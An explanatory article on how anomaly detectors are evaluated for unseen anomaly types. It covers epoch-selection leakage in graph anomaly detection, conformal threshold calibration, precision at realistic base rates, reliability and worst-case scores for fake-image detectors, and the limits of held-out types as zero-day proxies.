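*The Selection Rule Decides the Winner* (Hossain, Fuad and colleagues, 2026) measures how much one such choice matters in open-set graph anomaly detection, where the data are a network of linked items, such as accounts or products, and the detector looks for anomalous ones. Training makes hundreds of passes over the data, called epochs, and the detector's test score goes up and down between them. The selection rule determines which epoch's test score researchers report. Under the oracle rule, which the paper describes as typical of published results, they report the best test score from any epoch. Under the validation rule,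 they report the test score from the epoch that did best on a separate validation set, whose anomalies all come from the labelled type. Someone deploying a detector can use only the validation rule, because the oracle rule requires the test labels.

Hossain and colleagues ran their own detector, OUTPOST, and two earlier ones, DEMO and NSReg, on the same seven graphs. They trained each detector ten times for 400 epochs, using different random seeds, and scored every run under both rules. They labelled each anomaly type in turn, with 50 anomalies for training and 30 for validation. Before running the tests, they registered 40 predictions and the result that would refute each one. Twelve of the predictions proved false.

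Under the oracle rule, OUTPOST and NSReg each had the highest AUROC on three graphs, and DEMO had it on one. Under the validation rule, NSReg led on five, OUTPOST on two and DEMO on none. The leader changed on two graphs of products that customers buy together.

| Graph | Selection rule | DEMO | NSReg | OUTPOST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | Oracle | 0.888 | 0.876 | 0.870 |
| Photo | Validation | 0.774 | 0.793 | 0.791 |
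| Computers | Oracle | 0.778 | 0.837 | 0.851 |
| Computers | Validation | 0.727 | 0.785 | 0.771 |

On Photo, the gap between DEMO and OUTPOST was not statistically significant under either rule, so it is unclear from these data which is better. OUTPOST's AUROC on Photo fell by 0.079 from one rule to the other, much more than the typical difference of 0.014 between two methods under the oracle rule.

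The oracle rule inflates scores most on unseen types. When only anomalies of types absent from training are counted, OUTPOST scored 0.178 higher with the rule on Photo and 0.097 higher on Computers. This is probably because the validation anomalies are all of the known type, so the epoch that looks best on them may be a poor choice for other types. The lower scores from choosing the epoch on validation anomalies are more realistic, since a team in practice has no better guide to when to stop training.

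The size of the gain also varied with the source of the anomalies. OUTPOST gained 0.045 to 0.080 on three small graphs where researchers had relabelled minority classes as anomalies, but 0.002 to 0.014 on three graphs with real fraud labels. Hossain and colleagues caution that three fraud graphs are too few to isolate the cause. Each fraud graph also has only one anomaly type, so they can't be used to test detection of unseen types.

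Test data can also leak through settings other than the epoch. Selecting OUTPOST's other settings on the test set would have added another 0.016 to its score on Photo. Copying earlier results into a table of new ones also distorts comparisons. When Hossain and colleagues re-ran NSReg, it scored 0.037 to 0.097 higher than its published result on each of the four graphs that had one.

To avoid the leak, a team can tune on normal data, on the known types or on synthetic anomalies. If it has enough types, it can also divide them into three groups, one for training, one for tuning and one for the final test. The detector is then at least tuned on types it didn't train on.

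### Thresholds fixed on normal data

A held-out test should also fix the threshold before anyone looks at the held-out type. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) does this for six families of network attacks. For each family, the researchers retrain every detector on harmless traffic and the other five families. They reset the threshold on the same held-out harmless traffic each time, for a 1% false positive rate, and then measure recall on the missing family. They also compare this recall with each detector's recall on altered attacks. As the title states, resistance to altered attacks does not show that a detector will catch a missing family.

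Hossain and colleagues use a way of setting the threshold that comes with a guarantee, called split conformal calibration. (They apply it during training, to decide which unlabelled items to treat as anomalies.) Sort the scores of $n$ normal cases that played no part in training, from lowest to highest. For a false positive rate of at most $\alpha$, the threshold is the score in position

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil,$$

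where the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 normal cases and $\alpha=0.01$, this is the 990th score. A new normal case is equally likely to fall in any position among the 999, so it has a 1% chance of scoring above the threshold. The guarantee requires no assumption about the shape of the data. With fewer than 99 normal cases, however, the formula asks for a position beyond the end of the list, and no threshold from the data can guarantee 1%.

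The guarantee holds only if new normal cases come from the same source as the old ones. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a paper on prompt-injection detectors, describes an evaluation that tests this. It removes duplicates shared between data sets, fixes one threshold at a low false positive rate, and checks whether that threshold still works on a data set left out of training.

### Ten anomalies in a million events

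Even a 1% false positive rate can be far too high. Suppose a company's network handles a million events a day, ten of which are attacks, and its detector has a recall of 90%. The detector catches nine attacks but also raises about 10,000 false alarms (1% of the other 999,990 events), so fewer than one alarm in a thousand is a real attack.

On a test set with equal numbers of attacks and normal events, the same detector would have a precision of 99%, but its AUROC would be unchanged. A test report should therefore give the precision at the rate of attacks expected in use, or at least the recall at a false positive rate low enough that staff can handle the false alarms.

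For half of the alarms to be real at the same recall, the detector could raise only nine false alarms a day, a false positive rate of about one in 111,000. Guaranteeing that rate by conformal calibration would take at least 111,000 normal cases. Recall would usually fall at that rate. The one-class blood-pressure detector would have to accept every reading within about 44 points of 120, so it would catch about 7.5% of each sick group instead of 85%.

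### Reliability and the worst case

Separate scores for every type can make a long table, and people who have to choose a detector want a short summary that doesn't hide the failures. Dhakal and colleagues, who trained the fake-image detector SimLBR on blends of real and fake images, propose two summaries. The first, reliability, adapts the Sharpe ratio, which investors use to compare a fund's extra return with its risk:

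$$\text{Reliability}=\frac{\mu-A}{\sigma}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the detector's mean accuracy over all the image generators in the test, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its accuracy across those generators. $A$ is the accuracy of random guessing, 50%. The second summary is the detector's lowest accuracy on any generator.

The three detectors in the table were trained on fakes from ProGAN and tested on a benchmark of 16 generators. SimLBR has the lowest mean accuracy of the three but the highest reliability. It also has the best result when each detector is judged on the generator it handles worst.

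| Detector | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Reliability | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 92.8% | 7.9 | 5.40 | 73.3% |
| PatchCraft | 89.3% | 8.9 | 4.42 | 70.2% |
| SimLBR | 88.4% | 6.2 | 6.16 | 75.5% |

These means include ProGAN, the known type. Recalculating reliability from the other 15 generators gives about 6.6 for SimLBR and 5.3 for AIDE, so the order stays the same.

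Reliability can favor a consistently poor detector over a better but less consistent one. For example, a detector that is 60%, 61% and 62% accurate on three generators has a reliability of 11, while one that is 90%, 95% and 100% accurate has a reliability of 9, despite being far better on every generator. An unusually good result also adds to the measured risk. Reliability is therefore useful only alongside the mean and lowest accuracy.

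The lowest score is easier to interpret. Dhakal and colleagues call it an upper bound on the true worst case, since a future generator could be harder than any in the test. Adding generators to a test can lower this score but never raise it, so two detectors' lowest scores are comparable only if both were tested on the same set. Chance also affects the score more when a type has few examples. Because the score is an accuracy, it mixes errors on real images with errors on fakes. A detector that labels almost everything real scores about 50% on a balanced test, whichever generator made the fakes, so the score should be read alongside the recall on fakes.

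### Types that the test's builder already knew

A test that holds out anomaly types can only use types that someone has already noticed, collected examples of and named. Anomalies that nobody has noticed may well be harder to detect. The people who built the dataset may also have chosen which measurements to record with the known types in mind.

In network security, an attack type held out of training can be very different from a new threat. Jibunoh and colleagues found that intrusion detectors whose developers claim to catch zero-day attacks often detect unusual behaviour instead. A real zero-day attack exploits an unknown flaw and may produce ordinary traffic. Leaving an attack out of training makes its traffic unfamiliar to the detector, but the flaw behind it has been public for years. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* accordingly calls its held-out test a proxy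 for zero-day attacks.

Researchers can make the test more realistic by freezing a detector and its threshold and waiting for new types of anomaly to appear. For example, Ojha and colleagues' fake-image detector caught about half or more of the fakes from each of three held-out generators in 2023, but almost none from the newer generators that Jiang and colleagues tried in 2026.
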